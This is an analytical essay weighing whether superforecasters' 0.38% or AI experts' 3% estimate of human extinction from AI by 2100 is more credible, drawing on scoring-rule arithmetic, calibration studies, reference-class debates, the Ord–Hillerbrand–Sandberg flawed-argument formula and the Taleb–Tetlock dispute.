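Suppose there were a set of independent questions, all comparable to AI extinction in the relevant way. One forecaster, like the median superforecaster, gives each event a 0.38% chance, and another, like the median AI expert, gives each 3%. When an event doesn't happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the second had given it 97%. The ratio is 1.027, so one such question is weak evidence for the first forecaster. But the ratios multiply, and after 112 questions in a row with no event, the combined ratio is about 20 to 1 in the first forecaster's favour.

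A single event favours the high forecaster by about 8 to 1, because the high forecaster gave it a 3% chance and the low one gave it 0.38%. That offsets the evidence for the low forecaster from about 78 questions where no event occurred.

If the true rate is 0.38%, the chance that none of the 112 questions produces an event is about 65%, compared with about 3% if the true rate is 3%. A test would probably need more than 112 questions, since even if the low forecaster is right, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one event. On average, the evidence favors the correct forecaster by 20 to 1 after about 160 questions if the low forecaster is right and after about 83 if the high one is.

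The same arithmetic applies to another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, in which one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 1% and another at one in a million. They argue that no scoring rule adequately penalises someone who overstates rare risks by that much. The penalty on any single question is only about 0.01 on the logarithmic score, but it accumulates, and about 300 comparable questions without an event would favour the one-in-a-million forecaster by 20 to 1.

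All these figures depend on the questions being independent and comparable. A hundred questions about whether various banks will fail in the same month provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests, because one financial crisis could decide most of them. Nobody has a set of resolved questions that resemble AI extinction, since nothing like it has happened.

The XPT's designers knew about the difficulty. Three months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They noted that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good stand-ins for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

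### Overstating and understating a small risk

The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster much more for understating a small risk when the event happens than for overstating it when the event doesn't. Almost every time, the event doesn't happen, and a forecaster who said 3% scores only 0.027 worse than one who said 0.38%. If the event does happen, the forecaster who said 0.38% scores 2.07 worse, a gap about 78 times as large. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Metaculus, a public forecasting website, adopted the logarithmic score partly because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% that proves wrong.

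They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure about a small risk should rationally report the higher end of their range, and list this among the reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high. This is only partly right. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The report with the best expected logarithmic score is the average, 0.505%. Reporting it introduces no bias, because it is the forecaster's probability for the event once they account for their uncertainty, though it may look like a cautious exaggeration because it is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one.

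Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case about errors beyond the average. The same forecaster's expected penalty is about 0.0015 for rounding up to 1% and about 0.015, ten times as much, for rounding down to 0.01%. Someone who wants to avoid embarrassment therefore loses very little by rounding up, and the habit could inflate small probabilities a good deal before the effect showed up in the scores. FRI didn't pay by this score for the XPT's extinction questions about 2100, but forecasters may still have rounded up out of habit.

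Scoring penalizes a forecaster heavily for understating a risk only if the event happens on one of the scored questions. If a forecaster says 0.38% for 20 events that each have a 3% chance, there is a 54% chance that none of them happens, and the forecaster then scores better than someone who correctly said 3% every time. At lower probabilities, such a misleading run can last much longer. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the first event takes an average of a thousand questions to happen.

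The Forecasting Research Institute found that simple rules, such as assuming no change, did well on the XPT's resolved short-run questions partly because many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Until a few such events do happen, the forecaster who gives them the lowest probabilities will score best. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a forecasting record can hide exaggerated tail risks, but a record of ordinary length can hide understated ones just as well.

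### How low the superforecasters' skill reaches

Some evidence shows how well people forecast low probabilities, but only for those well above 0.38%. The largest body of it comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, in which Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. They tested whether exact percentages contain more information than vague phrases such as "unlikely" or "a fair chance". If the difference between 2% and 9% is only noise, rounding both to the same number should not make the forecasts less accurate.

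Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into equal bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and measured how much worse the scores became. With seven bands, the lowest runs from 0% to 14%, so rounding turns every forecast in it into about 7%. They used the 380 questions, not the individual forecasts, as their units of analysis because forecasts on the same question are not independent.

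Rounding changed the scores of forecasts in the lowest band as follows. A plus sign means rounding made the forecasts worse, and a minus sign means it improved them.

| Forecasters | Brier score, average change | Brier score, median change | Logarithmic score, average change | Logarithmic score, median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | +3.4% | −0.5% | −1.1% | −7.5% |
| Superforecasters | +85.8% | +32.2% | +70.4% | +55.0% |

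This is real support for premise 3. When a superforecaster said 2%, the event was a good deal less likely than 7%, and rounding threw away something useful. For forecasters in general, rounding up to 7% often improved the score, which suggests that many of their very low forecasts were too low. (The 70.4% figure was not statistically significant, but the median change of 55.0% was.)

The large percentages need careful interpreting because the superforecasters' scores were already close to perfect. Their median Brier score was 0.032, compared with 0.121 for everyone, so a small absolute loss looks large as a percentage.

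Friedman and colleagues also tried the scale that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015. It too has seven categories, but the lowest stops at 5%, so rounding turns a forecast of 1% into about 3%. The superforecasters' average loss overall was 40.4% with equal bands and 6.1% with the official ones, even though the official scale has wider bands elsewhere. Most of the loss with equal bands therefore seems to have come from moving forecasts near zero up to 7%. The study is strong evidence that superforecasters can tell 1% from 7%, but much weaker evidence that they can tell 1% from 3%.

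Scores on ordinary questions give no evidence of accuracy below 1%. The logarithmic score is infinite when an event forecast at 0% happens, so the researchers changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. These changes affected 19% of the data. The Brier score needed no such change, but small errors at these probabilities barely affect it. If superforecasters had said 0.1% for events that happened 1% of the time, the error would have added about 0.00008 per question to their expected loss, or a quarter of one percent of their median score. The 380 questions were too few to detect an error of that size.

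The average superforecaster could reliably divide the probability scale into about 11 bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Friedman and colleagues chose a conservative method, so superforecasters' real precision may well be better. Still, 0.38% and 3% would both fall in the lowest band.

Timing matters too, because a 1% forecast made a week before a deadline, when no troops have moved, is very different from a 0.38% forecast about the next 78 years. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. About 109,000 forecasts, or one in eight, were made in the last two weeks, when the answer was often nearly clear, and gave a probability within five points of 0% or 100%.

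### What happened when people were certain

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions during the first three years of the same tournament. They measured each person's confidence in the outcome they thought most likely against how often that outcome occurred. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. The researchers compare this very small overconfidence, about two points, with the record of weather forecasters, who are known for being well calibrated.

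The most confident forecasts came true less often than people expected. When people were 95% sure, they were right 90% of the time, so outcomes they gave a 5% chance happened about 10% of the time. People claimed to be completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts but were right in only 84% of those, so something they had given no chance happened about one time in six.

Early forecasts did worst, and people who were almost certain soon after a question opened were often wrong. Moore and colleagues compare them to batters swinging for a home run. Experience didn't help much, as people with three years in the tournament were calibrated about as well as people with one. This is a reason to doubt that feedback on ordinary questions teaches people to handle extreme probabilities.

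These error rates don't apply directly to the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the superforecasters' errors were probably smaller. The rates describe all of the project's forecasters, and Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters were much better than the rest at low probabilities. Training and teamwork also reduced overconfidence, from 4.3 points among untrained people working alone to 0.7 points among trained people in teams, and superforecasters worked in teams. But the other forecasters clearly underestimated the chances of unlikely outcomes. If the superforecasters did the same to a lesser degree, 0.38% would be too low.

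### Percentages and odds

Other evidence suggests that estimates given as percentages might be far too high. Alongside the XPT, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with FRI. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, similar to the experts' 6% and 3%.

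FRI then asked people from the same sample in a different way. It showed them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. For AI, the two ways of asking gave answers that differed by a factor of 600,000.

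People probably had no settled number in mind and were influenced by the scale in front of them, since they are unlikely to have come to think AI 600,000 times safer between the two questions. A percentage box suggests whole numbers, so a person who thinks something is very unlikely types 1 or 2. After reading examples about lightning and a newborn becoming president, the same person may write down a number in the millions, and the median answer for AI landed just beyond the president example. FRI changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more.

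Neither answer is a better guide to the real risk, because the odds version pushed people towards tiny numbers at least as strongly as the percentage version pushed them towards large ones. But the survey does undermine the public's 2%, which would otherwise look like independent support for the experts' 3%.

FRI ran the odds version on the public, not on the XPT's superforecasters or experts. Superforecasters use probabilities constantly, and many of the experts had thought about AI extinction for years, so the wording probably affected both groups much less. But if it moved superforecasters even a tenth as much as the public, measured in powers of ten, their median would still change almost fourfold, and the experts' median is only about eight times theirs. A repeat of the survey with superforecasters and AI experts, each randomly assigned to percentages or odds, would be cheap and would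 show how much the medians of 0.38% and 3% depend on the wording.

### Which way the error could run

The superforecasters' 0.38% could be too high, because people answering in percentages may stay too close to 1% and rounding a tiny risk up barely worsens their score under the usual scoring rules. It could also be too low. Moore and colleagues found that the most confident forecasters were wrong too often, and people who dismiss unlikely events score well during long periods when none happen. Nobody has measured either error below 1%, so there is no good basis for adjusting the estimate up or down.

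If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is too high, the ranking claim and the ceiling claim both hold, because the true risk is below 1% and even further from the experts' 3%. If it is too low, the ceiling claim fails first, once the true risk passes 1%, or about 2.6 times their estimate. In percentage points, their estimate remains closer to the truth than the experts' until the true risk passes about 1.7%, or 4.4 times their figure. In proportional terms, which may suit small probabilities better, it stops being closer at about 1.07%, just above the ceiling.

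An error by a factor of 2.6 is plausible. When the project's ordinary forecasters gave outcomes a 5% chance, those outcomes happened twice as often as they expected, even though the questions closed within months and the forecasters got regular feedback. Superforecasters do better on the same kind of question. But accepting the ceiling claim because of their record requires believing that they are also accurate to within a factor of 2.6 at probabilities more than ten times smaller, where nobody has checked their accuracy.

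## Events that have never happened and reasoning that may be wrong

Even if superforecasters could tell 0.38% from 3% on questions about wars, debt defaults and treaties, the argument for their low estimate would still need premise 4, that their skill carries over to events with no precedent. Critics object that nobody can find past cases similar enough to AI extinction to base an estimate on. They also object that the reasoning behind a small number may contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake may add more risk than the number itself.

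### Looking for a reference class

Forecasters usually begin with a *reference class*, the set of past cases similar enough to an event to supply a base rate. An insurer estimating a driver's crash risk looks at past accidents among drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no such class. They admit that this is a matter of degree, since no event has one correct class. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss, and the choice of accident data might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%. Choosing a class is harder for political events and, in their view, hopeless for AI extinction.

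People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

An unprecedented event can have a well-founded probability if a tested model connects it to things people have observed. No asteroid has come close to wiping out humanity, but researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the nearest equivalents are estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need. These are based on guesses about the brain and don't address the chance of losing control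 of AI.

Without a reference class or a model, the forecaster's record is the main remaining reason to trust the number. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without any evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Nobody would start preparing, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings.

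The comparison with the election forecaster is a little unfair, since the XPT's superforecasters wrote long explanations of their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these explanations contain the same speculation as anyone's, such as an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. The election forecaster also made an alarming claim, whereas the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is fairly reassuring. But if the election forecaster had put the chance of a landing at one in a million, most people would have agreed only because they already thought so, and the forecaster's record would still have added nothing.

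When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026, they wrote in a new introduction that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object only to this kind of forecast, and say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. They also say they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel of AI experts.

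### Hájek's problem and how far it reaches

*Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, makes a similar case using the example of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. The essay contrasts this with a 30% estimate of the chance of AI doom, which no outcome could show to be wrong.

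That test is too strict for a single forecast of any kind. If a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number isn't refuted whether or not the ceasefire happens. The essayist accepts this, and says the 17% is useful because the forecaster has given the same probability to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them happened. But the essayist thinks a record on ceasefires and elections is no guide to a forecaster's accuracy on AI extinction, because those questions had short deadlines, similar cases to draw on and feedback that allowed forecasters to correct themselves.

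The essayist also draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek to argue that forecasters must decide what kind of event a one-off event is before giving it a probability. AI extinction could be described as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe that strikes a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and the essayist sees no principled way to choose among them.

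Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of comparison cases matters. Under this rule, after n cases without an event, the chance that it happens in the next case is 1/(n + 2). Suppose a forecaster treats AI as the latest in a line of powerful technologies, none of which has destroyed humanity. Counting 31 earlier technologies as comparable gives 3%, the AI experts' median, while counting 261 gives 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. The history of technology doesn't settle which count is right. A forecaster who instead looks at what happened to species that met a more capable one may well get a much higher number.

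*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that versions of the main interpretations of probability face the reference class problem, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. This is a narrower claim than the essayist attributes to Hájek, which is that the problem affects every interpretation. Some versions seem to escape it, but Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions. A person who says that 0.38% is merely how confident they feel avoids the problem, but gives nobody else a reason to adopt the number.

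Hájek's problem also applies to the questions on which superforecasters built their reputation, so it doesn't by itself set AI extinction apart. A particular ceasefire or election can also be put into many classes, and superforecasters still predicted such events well. Careful people can evidently manage the problem when several reasonable classes exist and the results show which choices work. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a paper in the philosophy of science, making many predictions at once helps reduce the problem, but statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. The 0.38% estimate is an individual case, so it lacks the advantage of scale that a tournament record has.

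### Replies from forecasters

Tetlock argues that forecasters can nearly always find a broader class for an event that seems unique. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his discussion of Grexit, Greece's possible departure from the eurozone. No country had ever left, but Tetlock says Grexit could count as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. He extends this to events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that political events can be classed this way, but think extinction caused by AI is much further from anything in the historical record.

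Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) offer evidence in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that people can forecast unique events. The Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 one-time events, such as the 2012 Russian presidential election. Its combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. The project also trained forecasters to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case.

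This refutes the claim that one-off events can't be forecast. But the events called "unique" here are ones such as a president's impeachment or Iran's compliance with a treaty, and there have been other impeachments and other treaties. Mellers and colleagues warn that findings in one domain may not carry over to another.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and had previously worked at FRI, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in August 2024 in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She points out that other serious risks also lack a clear reference class. She cites James Acton's view that forecasting nuclear war from one historical use of nuclear weapons and a few close calls is about as hard as predicting the 2024 US election from results before 1804. Acton still thinks people should try, because doing so makes them ask which developments would raise or lower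 the risk.

Her best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, an article in *Foreign Policy* argued from past attacks that Moscow probably wouldn't invade. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The Metaculus forecasters did better than the article, whose reference class looked reasonable, because they gave weight to what was happening at the time. But they had more to go on than people forecasting AI extinction do, with fresh news every week and a deadline about a year away, and their probabilities were in the middle of the scale.

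Hickman also argues that numbers make disagreements clearer. She imagines one person who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. A cyberattack carried out with AI then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance and raises their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

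The first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it give a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction through the attack alone, which is ten times the person's original estimate for all paths together. Hickman's example is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a very small probability can contradict someone's other beliefs. Forecasters can check for such contradictions without waiting until 2100.

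### What a probability for a one-off event means

Scott Alexander defends giving such numbers at all in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose two outcomes are randomly labelled heads and tails. The chance of heads is 50% in each case, although we know far more about the fair coin than about the unknown process. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to show how much evidence supports it.

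He also explains why some people's numbers are better than others'. If the forecasting group Samotsvety gives a presidential impeachment a 17% chance, an oil trader who acts on the group's forecasts will do better over time than one who picks numbers at random. This is a good reason to trust Samotsvety about impeachments, but it depends on the trader using many forecasts and seeing how they turn out, so it gives no comparable reason to trust anyone's number for AI extinction.

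Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to report an uncertain opinion. He says that someone who knows nothing should say 50%, and that what we know moves us away from that. Past technologies haven't destroyed the world, which suggests a low figure, but AI seems more dangerous than many of them.

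Even the starting point of 50% depends on how we describe the possibilities, which is Hájek's problem again. An even split between "AI destroys humanity" and "AI doesn't" gives 50%, but an even split among "AI destroys humanity", "something else does" and "nothing does" gives a third.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They dispute only whether anyone's estimate for AI extinction is accurate enough to act on, and Alexander's essay gives little evidence that any estimate is.

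### Whether anyone has tested the choice of classes

Tetlock's Grexit example and the project's training both suggest that choosing reference classes well is part of superforecasters' skill, which gives premise 4 some support. Someone who habitually considers several classes is less likely to be misled by a single vivid comparison, such as a film about killer robots or a list of past technology scares that came to nothing.

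But the Good Judgment Project tested this skill on questions that had at least some good reference classes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, acknowledge that nobody has tested whether superforecasting methods can produce teams that cope with extreme risks.

Considering several reference classes helps most when their errors differ. If one class makes Grexit look too likely and another makes it look too unlikely, combining them brings the forecaster closer to the truth. Combining them doesn't correct the error if every class leaves out the same feature. Past technologies, industrial accidents and pandemics all lack an adversary that can plan against the people trying to stop it, and people disagree about whether AI could become one. Someone who thinks it couldn't will find these classes suitable and may think 0.38% is high, while someone who thinks it could will regard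 the average as too low. Their scores on other questions don't test either view.

The same objection applies to the AI experts, who have no better reference class and often rely on the comparison with a less capable species. The lack of good reference classes therefore doesn't make 3% more credible, but it does remove much of the support that the superforecasters' record would otherwise give their number. The ranking claim then depends more on arguments about AI.

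### When the argument may be unsound

The second objection comes from a paper about physics experiments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They answer that the report gives the chance only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

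P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues argue that one in a thousand is an optimistic rate of error. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study found that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes.

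Arguments can fail in their calculations, in their model of the situation or in the theory behind the model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Even with perfect arithmetic, his answer would have been far too low, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

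Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Physicists had put the risk of one such disaster below two in a billion per year at a collider in Brookhaven, New York, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that part of the reasoning was flawed. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they still concluded that the risk was tiny.

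*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, cited by Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. No argument about new physics is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

### The formula applied to 0.38%

Now let X be human extinction from AI by 2100, and let A mean that the reasoning behind the superforecasters' estimate is sound. Suppose that the risk is 0.38% if the reasoning is sound and 10% if it isn't. With a 5% chance of flawed reasoning, the total is

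0.95 × 0.38% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.86%

This is more than twice the original estimate but still below the 1% ceiling. The total passes 1% once the chance of a flaw reaches about 6.4%.

The result depends heavily on the risk if the reasoning is flawed:

| Risk if the reasoning is flawed | Total risk with a 5% chance of a flaw | Chance of a flaw that brings the total to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41% | 100% |
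| 3% | 0.51% | 23.7% |
| 10% | 0.86% | 6.4% |
| 25% | 1.61% | 2.5% |

The 3% row matches the earlier threshold of about 76% confidence in the superforecasters.

A possible flaw matters much less here than it did for the colliders. The 0.38% estimate hardly changes if we use Ord and colleagues' example of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and a one-in-a-thousand risk if there is one. Both figures would have to be much larger to threaten the ceiling. A 5% chance of a serious flaw seems modest for reasoning about a technology that doesn't exist yet, but the 10% risk if there is such a flaw needs its own defence.

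### Replies to the flawed-reasoning objection

Flawed reasoning could make an estimate too high or too low, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, almost any other value is higher. An estimate of 0.38% leaves slightly more room for the true risk to be lower. Even so, a 5% chance of flawed reasoning can lower that estimate by at most 0.02 percentage points, if the risk in that case is zero, and can raise it by nearly 5 points if the risk is close to 100%.

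Alexander gave a more helpful answer in an earlier post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Finding a flaw in an argument should move us back towards what we believed before we heard the argument. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, finding a bug in the model should move our estimate back towards 50%. If we find that we misunderstood the rules of a lottery with a billion players, we still have no reason to think that Bob in particular will win, so his chance stays at about one in a billion.

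The 10% in the example therefore stands for what someone would believe about AI without the superforecasters' reasoning. A person who starts at 10% and is 95% confident in that reasoning can't coherently estimate less than 0.5%, even if the reasoning would rule out extinction. But a person who starts at 0.1%, because powerful technologies haven't destroyed the world so far, has no reason to raise that estimate. Choosing a starting point means choosing a reference class, so the two objections depend on the same disagreement.

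Another reply is that the superforecasters may already have allowed for mistakes. Ord and colleagues wrote about calculations in scientific reports, whereas an estimate such as 0.38% is a forecaster's overall judgment. A careful forecaster may have started from a lower number and raised it to cover the chance of being wrong, in which case the formula would count the same doubt twice. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's view that the final probability has to include the uncertainty of the risk assessment, and say that people who forecast AI risk do worry about this.

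However, this reply limits what the forecaster can believe. The total risk can't be smaller than the part that comes from flawed reasoning, so anyone at 0.38% must think that the chance their reasoning is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, is at most 0.38%. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the risk given a flaw can be no higher than 7.6%. If the risk given a flaw is 10%, the chance of a flaw can be no higher than 3.8%. FRI could have asked the XPT's superforecasters for both numbers, which would have shown whether they had allowed for mistakes. The participants who entered exactly zero clearly hadn't allowed for any.

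A third reply is that the 10% is a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what the risk would be if a safety argument failed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. As the table shows, a sceptic can get almost any answer by choosing the inputs. So the formula can't establish that the true risk is 0.86%, but it can show what someone has to believe to accept the ceiling claim.

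Ord and colleagues used it this way for the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, and that the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only one in 10,000. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought anyone claiming such a low figure should justify it. A defender of the ceiling claim should likewise give a reason to think the risk would stay small if the main reasoning failed.

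The most serious objection is that the same step would inflate any far-fetched risk. A 5% chance that our reasons for dismissing an alien landing are flawed, and a 10% chance of a landing if they are, would give 0.5%, which nobody should believe. Ord and colleagues discuss an even more far-fetched case, the chance that dropping a pencil destroys the world. They answer that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that the world seems just as likely to end because someone *didn't* drop it, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, but this relies on the estimates in dispute.

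The pencil answer is better, and it shows that the 10% requires a specific account of how AI could kill everyone, one that still looks credible if the superforecasters' reasons for doubting it turn out to be wrong. The formula can't settle whether such an account exists. Many AI researchers think it does, while many superforecasters think that even a hostile AI would struggle to find and kill every isolated group of people.

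Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example would still rise about a hundredfold. The AI example is less robust to this kind of doubt. If the adjustment from 0.38% to 0.86% has only a 10% chance of being right, the estimate rises only to 0.43%.

### Taleb and Tetlock on yes-or-no forecasts

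A separate dispute concerns what tournament questions measure. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, and Tetlock tried to resolve it in a joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They distinguish "binaries", which pay off according to whether an event happens, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss can vary. They argue that most real risks are vanilla and that rare, extreme events affect vanilla exposures far more than binaries. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb complains that researchers too often use one as a stand-in for the other.

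Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the mathematics. Let K be a threshold, such as 100,000 deaths in a war, and let P(K) be the chance that the loss exceeds it. The contribution to expected loss from events above the threshold is

K × P(K) + the sum of P(x) over every loss x greater than K

A tournament question asks for P(K), which determines only the first part. The second part depends on how quickly the chance of exceeding a given loss falls as that loss grows. A common model makes the chance of exceeding x proportional to 1/x^α, so a smaller α makes very large losses more likely. If α is above 1, the second part equals the first divided by α − 1.

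Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 5% chance of a war with more than 100,000 deaths. The first part is 5% of 100,000, or 5,000 expected deaths. The second part adds 2,500 if α is 3, and 50,000 if α is 1.1. The forecaster gets the same score in both cases, although expected deaths are about seven times higher in the second. Taleb and colleagues believe that α is well below 1 for wars and pandemics. In that case the sum has no finite value, although real deaths can't exceed the world's population. They conclude that skill at estimating P(K) provides no information about the expected loss.

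In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors accused superforecasting researchers of a "masquerade", passing off tournaments as a way to measure extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that this was never the goal, because US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve. They compared Taleb's complaint to dismissing scientists who improve people's eyesight by 30% because nobody can yet see predators miles away.

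They also argued that the two approaches could work together. On their illustrative curves, superforecasters who raise the alarm often enough to catch half of all real threats also raise it in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Society can then decide how many false alarms to accept. But the benefit shrinks for rare events. If 30% of cases are real threats, 57% of superforecasters' alarms are correct, compared with 41% of ordinary forecasters'. If one case in a thousand is real, the figures are about 0.3% and 0.2%, so nearly every alarm from either group is false.

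Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are good statistical reasons to expect superforecasting methods to lose their power as events become rarer, and say nobody knows at what point they stop helping. But they ask how Taleb would decide which risks deserve precautions without estimating probabilities. Otherwise, they argue, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider. Taleb and colleagues answer that decision-makers should study the whole distribution of possible losses. They also reject the claim by Tetlock's side that the 2013 paper called the two approaches complementary, and say it meant the exact opposite.

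Taleb's main objection has little force against the XPT's extinction question. Extinction there means a population below 5,000, so the loss can't go much beyond the threshold, and a yes-or-no probability captures nearly all of it. His objection matters more for the XPT's catastrophe question, which sets only a minimum death toll. The superforecasters' median of 2.13% times that minimum, 800 million, gives 17 million expected deaths. But if we include their 0.38% chance that nearly all eight billion people die, the total is at least 44 million, and extinction accounts for about two thirds of it. (The medians come from separate questions, so this is only a rough illustration.)

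Part of his criticism does apply to the 0.38%. Extinction is the most extreme of the possible harms from AI, and estimating its probability means judging how quickly the chances fall as the harms get larger. Someone can be excellent at forecasting minor naval clashes without knowing how often they turn into world wars. The tournament researchers don't claim to have tested this. Tetlock and colleagues report their critics' argument that we might have to wait centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated on such extreme events, and that even then we would have seen only one run of history. They answer that people who rank such risks are judging probabilities anyway, and should try to do it better.

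## How the two groups did on questions about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had been resolved. Several were about how fast AI would improve, so they test the superforecasters and the experts on the subject they disagree about. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

### The 38 resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 analysis covered resolved questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. Participants had answered them in 2022, so some forecasts were made almost three years ahead, further than for most of the questions on which superforecasters had qualified.

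FRI expressed accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how far a score is from the typical one relative to the usual spread. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is equivalent to the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Superforecasters and experts were therefore similarly accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public.

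The near-tie doesn't rule out a modest advantage for one group, because it is based on 38 questions, a tenth as many as in the Good Judgment Project's main data set.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned quantities that move slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts did about one standard deviation better than the typical individual. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

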